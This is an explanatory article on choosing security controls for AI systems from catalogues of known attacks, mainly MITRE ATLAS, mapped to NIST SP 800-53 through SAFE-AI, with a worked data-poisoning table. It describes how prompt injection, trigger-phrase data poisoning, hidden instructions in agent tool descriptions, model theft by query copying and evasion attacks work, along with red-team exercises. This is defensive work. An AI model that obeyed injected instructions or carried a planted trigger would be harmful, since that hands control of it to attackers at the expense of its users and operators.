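# Using catalogues of known attacks to choose security controls for AI systems

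## Threat intelligence, attack techniques and security controls

A security control is a specific safeguard that an organisation puts in place and can check, such as an access rule or a log review. There are far more controls than any organisation can run, so a security team has to choose. One way is to start with attacks that somebody has already carried out or demonstrated. The team looks up each attack in a public catalogue, finds which controls address it, and puts those in place before someone uses the same attack against the organisation. Practitioners call this threat-informed defence. It was developed for ordinary computer networks, and teams now apply it to AI systems, which are vulnerable to some attacks that don't affect ordinary software.

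Catalogues of known attacks are built from threat intelligence. This is evidence about who carries out attacks, how, and against what targets, analysed so that defenders can act on it. Much of it comes as reports on single break-ins, which government agencies and security companies write after examining the victim's logs.

### Why methods outlast indicators

Such a report includes indicators, which are traces of one particular attack, such as the internet address the attacker connected from or the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). A defender can load a list of these into a firewall in minutes, but the attacker can replace them about as quickly. Changing one byte of a file gives it a new hash, and renting a server with a new address costs a few dollars.

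Attackers find it harder to change their methods than their file hashes or IP addresses. An attacker who makes a living by tricking staff out of their passwords and then reading their mail has tools and habits built around that method, and a defender who blocks it forces the attacker to learn another. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco drew this as a "Pyramid of Pain", with hashes and addresses at the bottom, where losing them barely bothers an attacker, and methods at the top. MITRE (2019), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, used the pyramid in slides introducing its own catalogue of attack methods. The pyramid is an argument about how hard it is for attackers to adapt, and is not based on measurements. A matching hash is still very good evidence that a known malicious file is on the machine, but it stops being useful sooner than knowledge of the attacker's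 methods.

Sometimes an attacker's address is no use to defenders even on the first day. In a break-in that CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, investigated, the attacker logged in with a former employee's account, which still had administrator rights. The attacker connected through the victim's own VPN (the encrypted link that staff use to work remotely), from an address inside the victim's internal range. CISA judged that the attacker wanted to blend in with legitimate traffic. No list of hostile addresses would have included that one, but any organisation that reads the report can check for old accounts that nobody closed.

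### One stolen password, four terms

Suppose somebody steals the password of a clerk in a company's finance department and uses it to sign in to the company's cloud services.

The attacker's goal at this stage is to get in. MITRE calls this kind of goal a tactic and names this one Initial Access. Later tactics in the same break-in might include staying in or gaining wider permissions.

A technique is a method an attacker uses to reach a tactic's goal, and a catalogue lists it under a fixed identifier. For example, MITRE lists signing in with a real user's password as T1078, Valid Accounts, and the cloud variant as T1078.004. One technique can serve several tactics. According to MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020), an attacker can use the same stolen cloud login to get in, stay in and gain higher privileges. The entry also lists 21 groups, campaigns and tools that have used the technique, drawing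 on intrusion reports from 2020 to 2026. Few of the addresses in the 2020 reports are probably still worth blocking, but attackers evidently still use the technique.

A mitigation is a general kind of defence that a catalogue links to one or more techniques. MITRE links seven mitigations to stolen cloud logins, including removing inactive accounts, training users, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. MITRE's *Multi-factor Authentication* (2019) links this last mitigation to 19 techniques, from password guessing to the destruction of stored data, so a team that deploys it against one attack gets some protection from the others.

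The advice to "use multi-factor authentication" becomes a control when a company sets its sign-in system to refuse any login without a hardware key, and an administrator pulls a monthly report of accounts that have no key registered. The report matters because a company with a good policy can still have an account without a second factor. MITRE records a case of this technique in which a ransomware group, Storm-0501, entered a victim's cloud through a top-level administrator account that had no second factor registered.

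Organisations often pick their controls from a published list. The main American one is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that the standards agency NIST maintains. A mapping is a recorded set of links from techniques to mitigations or controls. *T1078 Valid Accounts*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with industry partners, is a small part of one. It links the stolen password to SP 800-53 entries such as IA-2, on identifying and authenticating staff, and AC-6, on least privilege. Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. It doesn't keep the thief out of the clerk's account, but it limits the thief to the access the clerk needs.

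### ATT&CK

These identifiers come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour against ordinary computer systems, which MITRE compiles from observed attacks. Its best-known form is a large table in which each column lists the techniques for achieving one tactic.

ATT&CK mainly gave the field a shared vocabulary. Without one, two companies can describe the same break-in in different words, and a defender reading both reports can't easily tell that they match. MITRE (2019) proposed that analysts use the catalogue to compare reports across organisations, that defenders write detection rules against its techniques, and that red teams (staff who attack their own organisation with permission) use it to imitate specific attackers and find the gaps. Its use spread. CISA's report on the former employee's account gives an ATT&CK identifier after each step, such as T1133 for the connection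 through the VPN and T1078.002 for the account itself. By late 2025, according to *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025), organisations were mapping whole control frameworks to ATT&CK techniques, and analysts, threat hunters and incident responders were using its terms to talk to one another. Bergeron and Robbins also note a drawback, which is that MITRE revises the catalogue twice a year, so whatever a team has built on one version starts to go out of date when the next comes out.

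The current version is v20, from 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques (narrower variants, like the cloud one above) and 44 mitigations in the part covering company networks. The April edition, for v19, lists 222 techniques, 475 sub-techniques and the same 44 mitigations. The number of mitigations may not have grown because the existing ones cover the new techniques, or because nobody has written down new ones yet.

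Both releases added material on AI. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) lists April additions that include a technique for querying public AI services while planning an attack and another for generating content such as fake messages, audio and video. In October MITRE added techniques it describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams, counts nine additions in v20, including AI prompt injection.

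### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the target

MITRE's pair of adjectives covers two quite different situations, and it is easy to run them together.

In one, the attacker uses AI as a tool against an ordinary target. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) describes how the hacking group Kimsuky used language models to identify think tanks and government organisations for its targeted phishing emails. In a more ambitious case, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for core parts of a break-in at several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 (very likely the breach that MITRE added in October). Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the victims included a municipal water utility, where the attacker used the models to find and target the industrial control side of the network.

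Defenders have reason to worry about attackers' use of AI, but so far it hasn't changed much about which defences they need. For example, a hardware key still helps when an AI-written email has stolen a password. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found AI adding speed and scale to attack methods that defenders already face. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) at Anthropic sorted a year of such cases into ATT&CK's framework, although they think the results undercut the custom of judging an attacker's danger by technical sophistication or breadth of techniques.

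In the other situation, which is the subject here, the attacker targets the AI system through the model, the data it learns from, or the tools it can reach. MITRE catalogues these attacks separately in ATLAS, which is modelled on ATT&CK. Both situations can occur in one incident, such as when an attacker uses one model to write text that will fool another.

### The main attacks on AI systems

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document as a single sequence of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions. The attacker can type the text in directly or leave it in an email or on a web page for the model to read.

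In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The model may behave this way only when a certain phrase appears, which makes the fault hard to find by ordinary testing. Deleting the bad data doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it. MITRE also uses the term for an attack that involves no training, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, in which the attacker plants a document where an AI system's search tool will fetch it. The document may contain a prompt injection.

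In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an image, sound or piece of text until the model gets it wrong. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS material, describes a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's red team used physical means to get past a commercial face identification service, aiming to cause a specific misidentification. In another exercise that year, a Microsoft team set out to make a model misclassify an image by using an automated system to alter it repeatedly.

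Model theft gives an attacker a working copy of someone else's model. The attacker can steal it directly by copying the file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and may need only a stolen password to the right storage account. The attacker can also copy it indirectly by sending the model many questions and training an imitation on its answers, which the owner may mistake for heavy use by an ordinary customer.

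In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something the system's builders get from others, such as a software package, a dataset or a pre-trained model. These attacks can also involve stolen passwords. According to MITRE's entry on cloud accounts, a group called TeamPCP used stolen logins for GitHub and software package repositories to insert malicious code into the automated pipelines that build and release software. An AI system built from such packages will include any malicious code they contain.

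Misuse of an agent's tools has become more pressing as companies give AI systems more to do. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading mail or running code. Microsoft (2026) warns that a prompt injection, which would produce a bad answer from a plain chatbot, can trigger an action when used against an agent. In Microsoft's example, a finance team's agent reads a short description of each tool to learn what it does, and an attacker hides instructions in one of those descriptions. Researchers at Invariant Labs disclosed this kind of attack in April 2025, and by 2026 Microsoft was reporting its use against a growing range of company agents. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with the tool itself as well as its description. After either kind of tampering, the tool may secretly send data out or run commands until someone notices.

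The finance case combines prompt injection, supply-chain compromise and tool misuse, and Microsoft files it under two headings of an industry list of risks to agents. Real attacks on AI systems often combine techniques in this way, so anyone who looks one up in a catalogue should expect to find several relevant entries.

### Where a team can start

A team protecting such an agent could start from known attacks. It would read Microsoft's account, look up the techniques, and perhaps decide to require someone to approve every change to a tool's description.

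It could start instead from a baseline, a standard set of controls that an organisation applies to every system of a given kind, whatever attacks people are currently reporting. The agent would then get the same access rules, logging and reviews as its neighbours, plus whatever the standard adds for AI, as NIST's planned additions to SP 800-53 will. (Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write AI, hence the title of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, although Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms still in use on departments' websites.)

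The team could instead start from the damage an attack could do. It would assume that a hidden instruction will eventually get through, ask what the agent could then do to the company, and remove the agent's ability to send payments without a person's approval.

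## The case for starting from known attacks

The fullest case for starting from known attacks comes from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and the banks, security companies and technology firms that take part in its research. Sundar, who runs the Center's research programme, argues in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (2025) that attackers are already exploiting AI systems as businesses adopt them. The Center's answer is to share news of each attack quickly, learn to reproduce it, and work out what would stop it.

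The reason to start from known attacks is that security teams have limited time. People can imagine more ways for a language model to go wrong than a team could guard against, and the attacks that have already worked make a shorter and better-grounded list.

### Spending effort where attackers do

In ordinary software, for example, people who find a flaw in a program usually report it to a public register, and every security team that runs the program has to decide how soon to fix it. The register gains tens of thousands of flaws a year, but attackers exploit only a small share of them.

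A team that follows reports of attacks can fix the few dangerous flaws this week and leave the rest to routine updates. If it fixed flaws in random order instead, it would spend most of its time on ones that nobody exploits. The advantage grows as the register of flaws gets longer, because the number of harmless flaws increases while the team's hours stay the same.

This argument applies to AI systems only by analogy. A software flaw is one mistake in one product, and the maker can usually patch it. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists methods instead, and a method such as prompt injection can work against almost any product built on a language model, with no patch to install. ATLAS is also far shorter than catalogues of software flaws. It has about a hundred techniques, so a team can read all of it. But it doesn't give how often attackers use each technique, so a team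 can't use it to work out how much of the list could safely wait.

Still, tracking what attackers do would have helped in some AI cases. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) describes one that MITRE calls ShadowRay. Ray is software that companies use to spread AI work over many machines, and the part of it that accepts jobs did not check whether the sender had permission. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or an intended feature, so security scans left it out. Over seven months, unknown attackers ran their own jobs on other people's machines, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. The paper cites an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time. Once reports of the attacks came out, they gave security teams a very good reason to check Ray's job system, which scan results had not done.

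### Acting before the incident

The case study came too late to help the companies that lost computing time during those seven months. Threat-informed defence always needs an earlier victim, or at least an earlier experiment, and its supporters promise that everyone else can act before they are attacked.

A catalogue of known attacks is more useful when news of attacks spreads quickly. In 2024 MITRE and the Center began a programme called Secure AI, and that September they opened a website where trusted contributors can submit and receive anonymised accounts of attacks on working AI systems. Colter and colleagues compare it to CVE, the register of software flaws that MITRE runs, and to a similar scheme in aviation. Anonymity probably matters a good deal here, since few companies want to reveal that their AI systems have been successfully attacked.

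The programme's next phase ended with the April 2026 updates to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit it with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. It also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and helped to produce the first "Rapid Response Report", a quicker analysis for when a major AI incident breaks.

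A catalogue that includes experiments can help companies prepare for an attack before it has harmed anyone. ATT&CK draws on observed attacks, while ATLAS also includes "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023). CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a training company, describes one such demonstration from 2020, in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud resources. Without touching the code, the team sent the model enough queries to train a working copy, searched for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Any company with a model that approves requests can respond by limiting how many queries one account may send, before a real attacker tries the same method.

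Acting early matters more against some AI attacks than against most ordinary ones. A company can cancel a stolen password in a minute, but deleting poisoned data doesn't repair a model that has already been trained on it. Checks on incoming data are therefore most useful before training starts.

### How ATLAS grew

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021. The release notes from MITRE (2021) list 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. They list no mitigations, and more than two years later MITRE was still calling its mitigations a draft set. So for some time the catalogue was much better at describing attacks than at suggesting responses to them.

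The September 2025 release of MITRE's catalogue listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. It included the first large set of techniques aimed at agents, which MITRE wrote with the security company Zenity. These include planting text in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, and having the agent send a company's data out through one of the agent's own tools.

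The data file that MITRE (2026) released in May has 101 techniques. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in the same release and about 170 techniques, including sub-techniques. That explains why *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), from EC-Council, another training company, counts 170 techniques, along with 35 mitigations. A later section covers whether this growth has kept up with attackers.

### What a team finds in it

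Like ATT&CK, ATLAS is a table with a column for each tactic. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics in its July release and cross-references 14 of them to the matching tactics in ATT&CK. An attack on a company's AI system often starts with a stolen password and movement through the network, so a defender can follow most of it in familiar terms.

The two columns that exist only in ATLAS cover the model itself. AI Model Access covers the attacker's access to the model, which ranges from knowing its internals to using a product that contains it. This column also includes access to the physical place where the system collects its data, such as the street in front of a camera. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on or crafting the input that will fool it. Access rules can't stop attackers from training a model on their own computers, and MITRE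 admits that some of this preparation is hard to counter because attackers can do it offline.

Each technique has its own entry. In AML.T0002, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, the attacker collects published models, datasets or configuration files, preferably the victim's own. MITRE marks it as relevant to predictive, generative and agentic AI (roughly, classifiers, systems that produce text or images, and agents). The description includes techniques that tend to come next, such as building a copy of the victim's model. It also covers where the files are kept. Some are on the victim's servers, so defenders may have a record of who downloaded them.

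Mitigations are more general than controls, so a team still has to turn each one into a control. For example, Colter and colleagues describe the AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and other components inside a system, which helps a buyer notice a component that someone has tampered with. They also describe telemetry logging, which records who queries a model and who opens its files.

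A case study lists the techniques used in one attack, in order. CyberDefenders suggests reading it one step at a time, asking at each step whether the team would have seen anything and what would have detected the next one. This is a good use of a case study. However, CyberDefenders presents all case studies as real attacks rather than hypotheticals, which is wrong if "real" means that a criminal carried them out, because many are exercises, like Microsoft's.

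MITRE also publishes the whole catalogue as data, with the tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies in a single file, and provides a version in STIX, a standard format that security products use to exchange threat information. A team can load the STIX version into MITRE's Navigator, a web tool for colouring in and annotating the table, alongside the data from ATT&CK. A company that keeps its list of controls in a database can link each control to a technique's identifier and, after a new release, use a script to find the entries that have changed.

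### Three levels of evidence

Since September 2025, MITRE has marked each technique with a level of evidence, which it calls maturity. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter present the website's filter for these levels as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones when setting priorities.

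The levels grade the evidence that a technique has worked, and have little to do with how difficult or damaging it is. For example, one ATLAS sub-technique is reading a target's conference papers to learn about its models. This is easy to do, but MITRE rates it only Feasible, while it rates reading the target's preprints (papers posted online before peer review) as Demonstrated. Preprints are surely no easier to read, so the likely explanation is that somebody used a preprint in a documented exercise and nobody has yet documented the same for a conference paper.

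A sub-technique can also have a lower level than its parent technique. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. A team that looked only at Realized entries would see the general technique but miss the specific entry for datasets.

These levels are the closest thing in ATLAS to a count of how often attackers use a technique, but they are coarse. MITRE's definition of Realized requires only one incident, so a technique that one attacker tried once gets the same level as one that attackers use every day. A team can use the filter to find techniques that attackers have used outside the laboratory. To decide which of these to deal with first, the team needs the case studies, its own logs, and some knowledge of who would want to attack it.

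### Words that two professions can share

Protecting an AI system takes both security analysts and machine-learning engineers, who trained in different fields and don't always understand each other. CyberDefenders says that before ATLAS, descriptions of attacks on machine learning were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own terms.

Researchers use the term "membership inference", for example, for working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An analyst new to the term may not know what to make of it, but ATLAS lists it under exfiltration, the word analysts already use for stealing data. The analyst can then ask whose data is at risk and who would notice the theft, and the engineer can explain which queries the attack would use. Colter and colleagues mention researchers who recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training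 data from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. The researchers then used membership inference to separate what the model had memorised from what it had made up, and the memorised text included personal information. What an engineer would describe as a result about memorisation is a data breach to an analyst.

MITRE's 2023 leaflet lists informing "security analysts and AI developers/implementers" among the purposes of ATLAS. It also quotes Microsoft, which helped to build the catalogue, calling it the field's "de facto Rosetta Stone". Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) is more useful as evidence because the software consultancy draws on its own projects. Thoughtworks finds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. It didn't measure this, but its experience fits what ATT&CK did for ordinary security. Even with a shared vocabulary,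 two people may pick different entries for the same attack, and a later section covers how often they agree.

### A reason for each control

Security controls tend to pile up. Someone adds an approval step after a scare and then leaves, and years later nobody dares to remove it because nobody knows what it was for. A team that starts from known attacks records which attack each control is meant to address, so it can later check whether the control is still needed.

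Suppose the finance team in Microsoft's example decides that a person must approve every change to the descriptions of its agent's tools, and records AI Agent Tool Poisoning as the reason. When a manager complains that approvals take two days, the team can explain what they are meant to prevent. If the company later stops using outside tools, that reason mostly no longer applies, and the team can reconsider the approvals. If MITRE publishes a case in which the attacker changed the tool's code but not its description, the team can see that its approval step would have missed the attack.

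Catalogues of known attacks also help people outside the security team. According to CyberDefenders, fixed identifiers let risk, audit and engineering staff name a specific attacker behaviour in a policy instead of writing about "AI risk" in general. An auditor can check whether a company has addressed a named technique much more easily than whether it has managed "AI risk".

A written reason explains why somebody chose a control but doesn't prove that the control works. It can also make a weak control look better than it is, because a table row with an attack identifier in it looks finished. Supporters of threat-informed defence address this by testing the control against the attack that justified it.

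### The same identifier in planning, testing and detection

Testing is easier if the testers use the same list as the people who chose the controls. In most large companies, different staff plan a system's defences, attack it with permission, and watch it for signs of trouble. If they all use ATLAS, the testers can try the techniques the planners worried about, the analysts watching the system can look for them, and anyone can spot an entry that one group has covered and another has forgotten.

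When planning, a team goes through the table with a particular system in mind. CyberDefenders suggests, as rules of thumb, that a model the public can query is exposed to copying and evasion, and that a model retrained on what users submit is exposed to poisoning. For most systems, many of the columns will not apply, which saves time.

MITRE maintains Caldera, a tool that tests systems by automatically carrying out known attacks in a safe setting. In 2023 it added two plugins with attacks from ATLAS. The Secure AI programme has since written playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's own chatbot. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the accompanying code lets testers swap in different models, and MITRE plans to publish it and connect it to Caldera. Outside MITRE, *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), a research paper for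 the SANS security school, takes one ATLAS mitigation and proposes automated tests of how well it resists prompt injection. The tests run while engineers are still building the system, when a failure is easy to fix.

For detection, a team compares the catalogued techniques with the records its systems keep. CyberDefenders believes most teams find they can't detect attacks on the model itself, because nobody logs model queries closely enough to notice someone copying the model, and nobody reviews an agent's prompts and tool calls. CyberDefenders sells training for analysts, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but any team can easily check the claim against its own logs. Intel also pressed for better logging during the Secure AI work.

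ATLAS identifiers have begun to appear outside ATLAS. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, uses the ATLAS number, AML.T0051, and the ATLAS definition on its *LLM Prompt Injection* page. When a plan, a test report and an alert all use the same number, readers can tell that they refer to the same attack.

### What NIST and OWASP offer

ATLAS isn't the only list of attacks on AI. On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) arranges attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage in a system's life when the attack happens, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The co-authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK's AI Security Institute.

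The draft continues a NIST series whose 2025 edition added an index of attacks and mitigations. The new draft concentrates on agents and has a second index for attacks on them. NIST (2026) says the indexes make "fine-grain referencing" possible, so a reader can cite a single attack, much as people cite an ATLAS number.

The two catalogues suit different jobs. NIST's team drew on a review of the research literature, conversations with experts and its own research, and organised its catalogue around the attacker's position. That helps a designer decide what to assume, for example whether an attacker will have a copy of the model or only be able to send it questions. ATLAS sets out attacks step by step, which is more useful for making sense of an incident report. It also marks which techniques have appeared in real incidents. NIST hopes that other standards and practice guides will adopt its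 terms, so some teams may use them without reading the document itself.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the ten main security risks in web applications, publishes similar lists for applications built on language models and for agents. These are short enough for a developer to read in one sitting. They include design weaknesses as well as attacks. The 2025 list for language models includes both prompt injection, which is an attack, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its job needs. The company creates this second weakness itself, and the remedy is to remove the extra permissions whether or not anyone has attacked yet.

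CyberDefenders recommends using all three, with ATLAS for techniques and cases and the others for vocabulary and describing risks. ATLAS is the natural place to start when choosing controls from known attacks because it has the cases.

### Who uses it

Large organisations clearly think ATLAS is worth some of their staff's time. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 of them for work on Secure AI, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens, Lloyds Banking Group and HCA Healthcare. Of the 15 partners that Colter and colleagues named in 2024, ten were still listed in 2026. Companies that had found the catalogue useless would probably have left. However, the list of partners is not evidence that these organisations use the catalogue to choose controls, since they could help write it without doing so.

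The evidence that ATLAS is useful in everyday work comes mostly from companies with something to sell. Zenity maintains that ATLAS has grown from a research framework into a practical resource for daily operations, but Zenity sells security for agents and wrote many of the ATLAS techniques that cover them. In *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS*, CrowdStrike promises that teams can assess AI risks as rigorously as they assess risks to other systems, but CrowdStrike is both a security supplier and a Secure AI partner. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK a "global gold standard" with users from small organisations to the biggest American companies. That may well be true of ATT&CK, but it doesn't show that ATLAS, the newer catalogue modelled on it, is also widely used.

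Observers with less at stake are less enthusiastic. In April 2026 Thoughtworks rated ATLAS "Assess" in its regular technology survey. That rating means worth exploring and is two steps below a recommendation to adopt. In August, *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026), an opinion piece by a member of a working group at the professional association ISACA, urged security teams to explore "emerging" AI security frameworks. This suggests that most teams were not already using one.

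## How a known attack is linked to specific controls

An ATLAS entry describes an attack and names a few general defences against it. But a security team needs specific controls that it can install on a particular system and that an auditor can check.

### From a technique to evidence

The full chain runs from a technique to a mitigation, then to a control, and finally to evidence that the control exists. For example, ATLAS lists training data poisoning as technique AML.T0020 and links it to several mitigations, including Sanitize Training Data. This advice is sound but too general to implement as written, because it doesn't specify which data to clean, what counts as poisoned, or who decides. One engineer might delete duplicate records and another might have a person read every new example, and an auditor would have no grounds for saying that either had failed to sanitise the data.

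Other ATLAS mitigations are just as general. For example, "Use Ensemble Methods" means running several models together so that an attacker has to fool more than one, but the team still has to decide which models to use and how many. MITRE can't easily be more specific, because it writes for organizations as different as hospitals and banks.

A control specifies what will be done in one system, who will do it and when. For example, a company might set its training system to reject any file that hasn't passed an automatic label check, and have a data engineer review the rejected files every Monday. An auditor can then ask for last month's log of checks and the engineer's notes. If nobody can produce them, either the check isn't running or nobody is reviewing the rejected files.

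Entries in SP 800-53 are more specific than mitigations, but a team that selects one still has to work out the details. For example, SI-10, on validating input, requires an organisation to check the information that enters its system, but the organisation chooses which inputs to check.

### Many attacks, many controls

One attack technique usually calls for several controls. For example, an attacker can poison data at a supplier, on its way across a network, or in the company's own storage. Most controls also help against several techniques. A table of controls for AI systems from RAND, a research institute, lists the weaknesses each control addresses and gives a reason. It links the control on securing keys, passwords and certificates to five entries from three OWASP lists, ranging from broken authentication to model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its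 training data.

The same control can apply to many threats. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE report that links attacks on AI to SP 800-53 controls, lists least privilege (AC-6) against 10 of its 40 threats. Applying that one control therefore helps against many threats, but a table of controls can make the system look safer than it is. If an administrator gives an agent too many permissions, the defence against several threats weakens at once, while every row in the table still shows a control. Overlap also makes controls harder to retire. When the attack that justified an approval step no longer applies, the team should check whether the step also protects against something else.

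### SAFE-AI's table of threats

Kressel and colleagues wrote for people who secure and assess US federal systems. Federal agencies generally choose their controls from SP 800-53, and in April 2025 NIST hadn't yet adapted it to AI. (NIST's overlays, which a later section covers, also start from a mapping: NIST (2026) links its own list of AI attacks to SP 800-53.)

SAFE-AI divides a system into four parts:

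- the environment, meaning the network, computing power and storage
- the platform, meaning the operating system, the application and the AI software
- the model
- the data used to train and tune the model

Kressel and colleagues then give each of the 40 threats the number of at least one related technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK. For each threat, they also write a paragraph on what is different about AI, and this paragraph often suggests mitigations. They then list the SP 800-53 controls that matter for each of the four parts, leaving a cell empty where they see none. The last column describes the residual risk, the risk that remains once the chosen controls are working.

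In the threat called loss of models, an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. The controls listed for the environment include enforcing access rules (AC-3), least privilege, and least functionality (CM-7), which means turning off features the system doesn't need. The only control listed for the data is least privilege. The residual risks listed are that access rules do little about insiders and that someone could corrupt a model unnoticed.

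Dividing the system into parts is useful because the same control can require different work in each one. For example, least privilege on the platform partly means limiting what a plugin can access, while for the data it means limiting who can read or change the training sets.

Kressel and colleagues mark 100 controls as potentially affected by AI. Their table also shows which of NIST's standard baselines include each control, and 85 of the 100 are in at least one. An agency may therefore have most of them in place before considering attacks on AI. SAFE-AI mainly gives the agency a reason to extend those controls to the model and its data. The 15 outside the baselines include provenance (SR-4), or recording where a component came from, and tainting (SI-20), or planting marks in a model or dataset so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy.

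Other organisations will have to adapt the table. One row describes a threat to Google DocumentAI, a product that reads scanned documents, and another describes the risk of forms bypassing an "IRS gatekeeper", so parts of the table probably began as work for the US tax agency. SAFE-AI also contains small mistakes. For example, AC-7 is about failed login attempts, but the first questions listed for it are about how many sessions a user can have open and when the system disconnects idle users.

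### The steps of NIST's process that change

NIST's Risk Management Framework for federal systems has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. SAFE-AI changes the prepare, select and assess steps.

Kressel and colleagues add to four of the 18 preparation tasks. They recommend that the organisation find AI experts, reconsider how much AI risk it will tolerate, use SAFE-AI in its wider risk assessment, and check that the controls its systems share are suitable for AI.

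The team uses the table to choose controls, adapt them and assign each to a part of the system. It then writes them into the system's security plan, so the plan covers attacks on AI as well as the usual threats. Senior managers approve the plan as before.

SAFE-AI gives assessors interview questions for each control, with sample answers that contain blanks. Under least privilege, for example, an assessor asks what permissions each plugin has and how the organisation keeps them from becoming excessive. These questions should help an assessor who has never examined an AI system. But a system's owner can fill in a blank without having done much. The sample answer on how the team tests a model against adversarial attacks already includes the claim that the team does so regularly, and leaves only the method blank. A careful assessor would also ask to see the test results.

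Kressel and colleagues consider the other four steps largely unaffected. One of these is authorisation, when a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system run. The residual-risk column could help that official decide.

### Data poisoning from start to finish

Suppose a company uses a model to flag suspicious invoices and retrains it every month on invoices that its staff have labelled. Someone who plans to send fake invoices could add a few hundred examples to the training data, all labelled "genuine" and containing a certain phrase. After the next retraining, the model might pass any invoice with that phrase in it.

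A team worried about data poisoning can look up AML.T0020 in SAFE-AI. Its row lists six controls, one of which (SC-8) appears under three parts of the system. The row lists no controls for the platform. In the table below, the first two columns follow Kressel and colleagues, and the other two illustrate what the company might do.

| Part of the system | SP 800-53 entry | The company's control | Evidence that it exists |
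|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | SC-7, guarding the network's boundary | Block outside connections to the training network | Firewall rules and a log of refused connections |
| Environment, model, data | SC-8, protecting information in transit | Encrypt and sign every file that moves between labelling, storage and training | A test in which the system rejects an altered file |
| Data | AC-14, actions allowed without logging in | Require a login to add or change a label | A failed attempt to change one anonymously |
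| Data | CM-7, least functionality | Accept new examples only from the labelling tool | A list of the connections that storage accepts |
| Data | SI-4, monitoring the system | Send an alert when one account labels an unusual number of invoices | Past alerts and what staff did about them |
| Data | SI-10, validating input | Check every new example before training | A log of checks, with reasons for each rejection |

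The assessor then asks questions to check whether these controls are in place. Under SI-10, the assessor asks how the company knows that nobody has tampered with its training data, and Kressel and colleagues expect the answer to mention hashes. If the company takes a hash when a file arrives, it can detect any later change to the file, but the hash can't show that the file was clean on arrival. Under SI-4, the assessor also asks how the company knows that nobody had poisoned the data before the company acquired it. To answer that, the company needs other evidence, such as the supplier's records or an inspection of the training examples.

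The company can also look for signs of poisoning in the trained model. Kressel and colleagues suggest building a test set with labels that people have checked, comparing the model's answers with those labels, and tracing any errors back to their source. They list as a residual risk that this trusted data may be incomplete or may differ from the data the system receives in use. If no invoice in the company's test set contains the attacker's phrase, the poisoned model will pass the test.

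The team shouldn't stop at this row either, because it contains no controls on suppliers and doesn't limit which logged-in staff can change the training data. SAFE-AI covers bought data in its supply chain row, where the controls include provenance records and staff training. The row on unauthorised access includes least privilege for stored data. Another row covers backdoors, which are the kind of hidden fault the invoice attacker wants, and lists 14 controls for the environment alone. A team that followed one ATLAS number to one row would miss all of these controls.

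### A row with a single control

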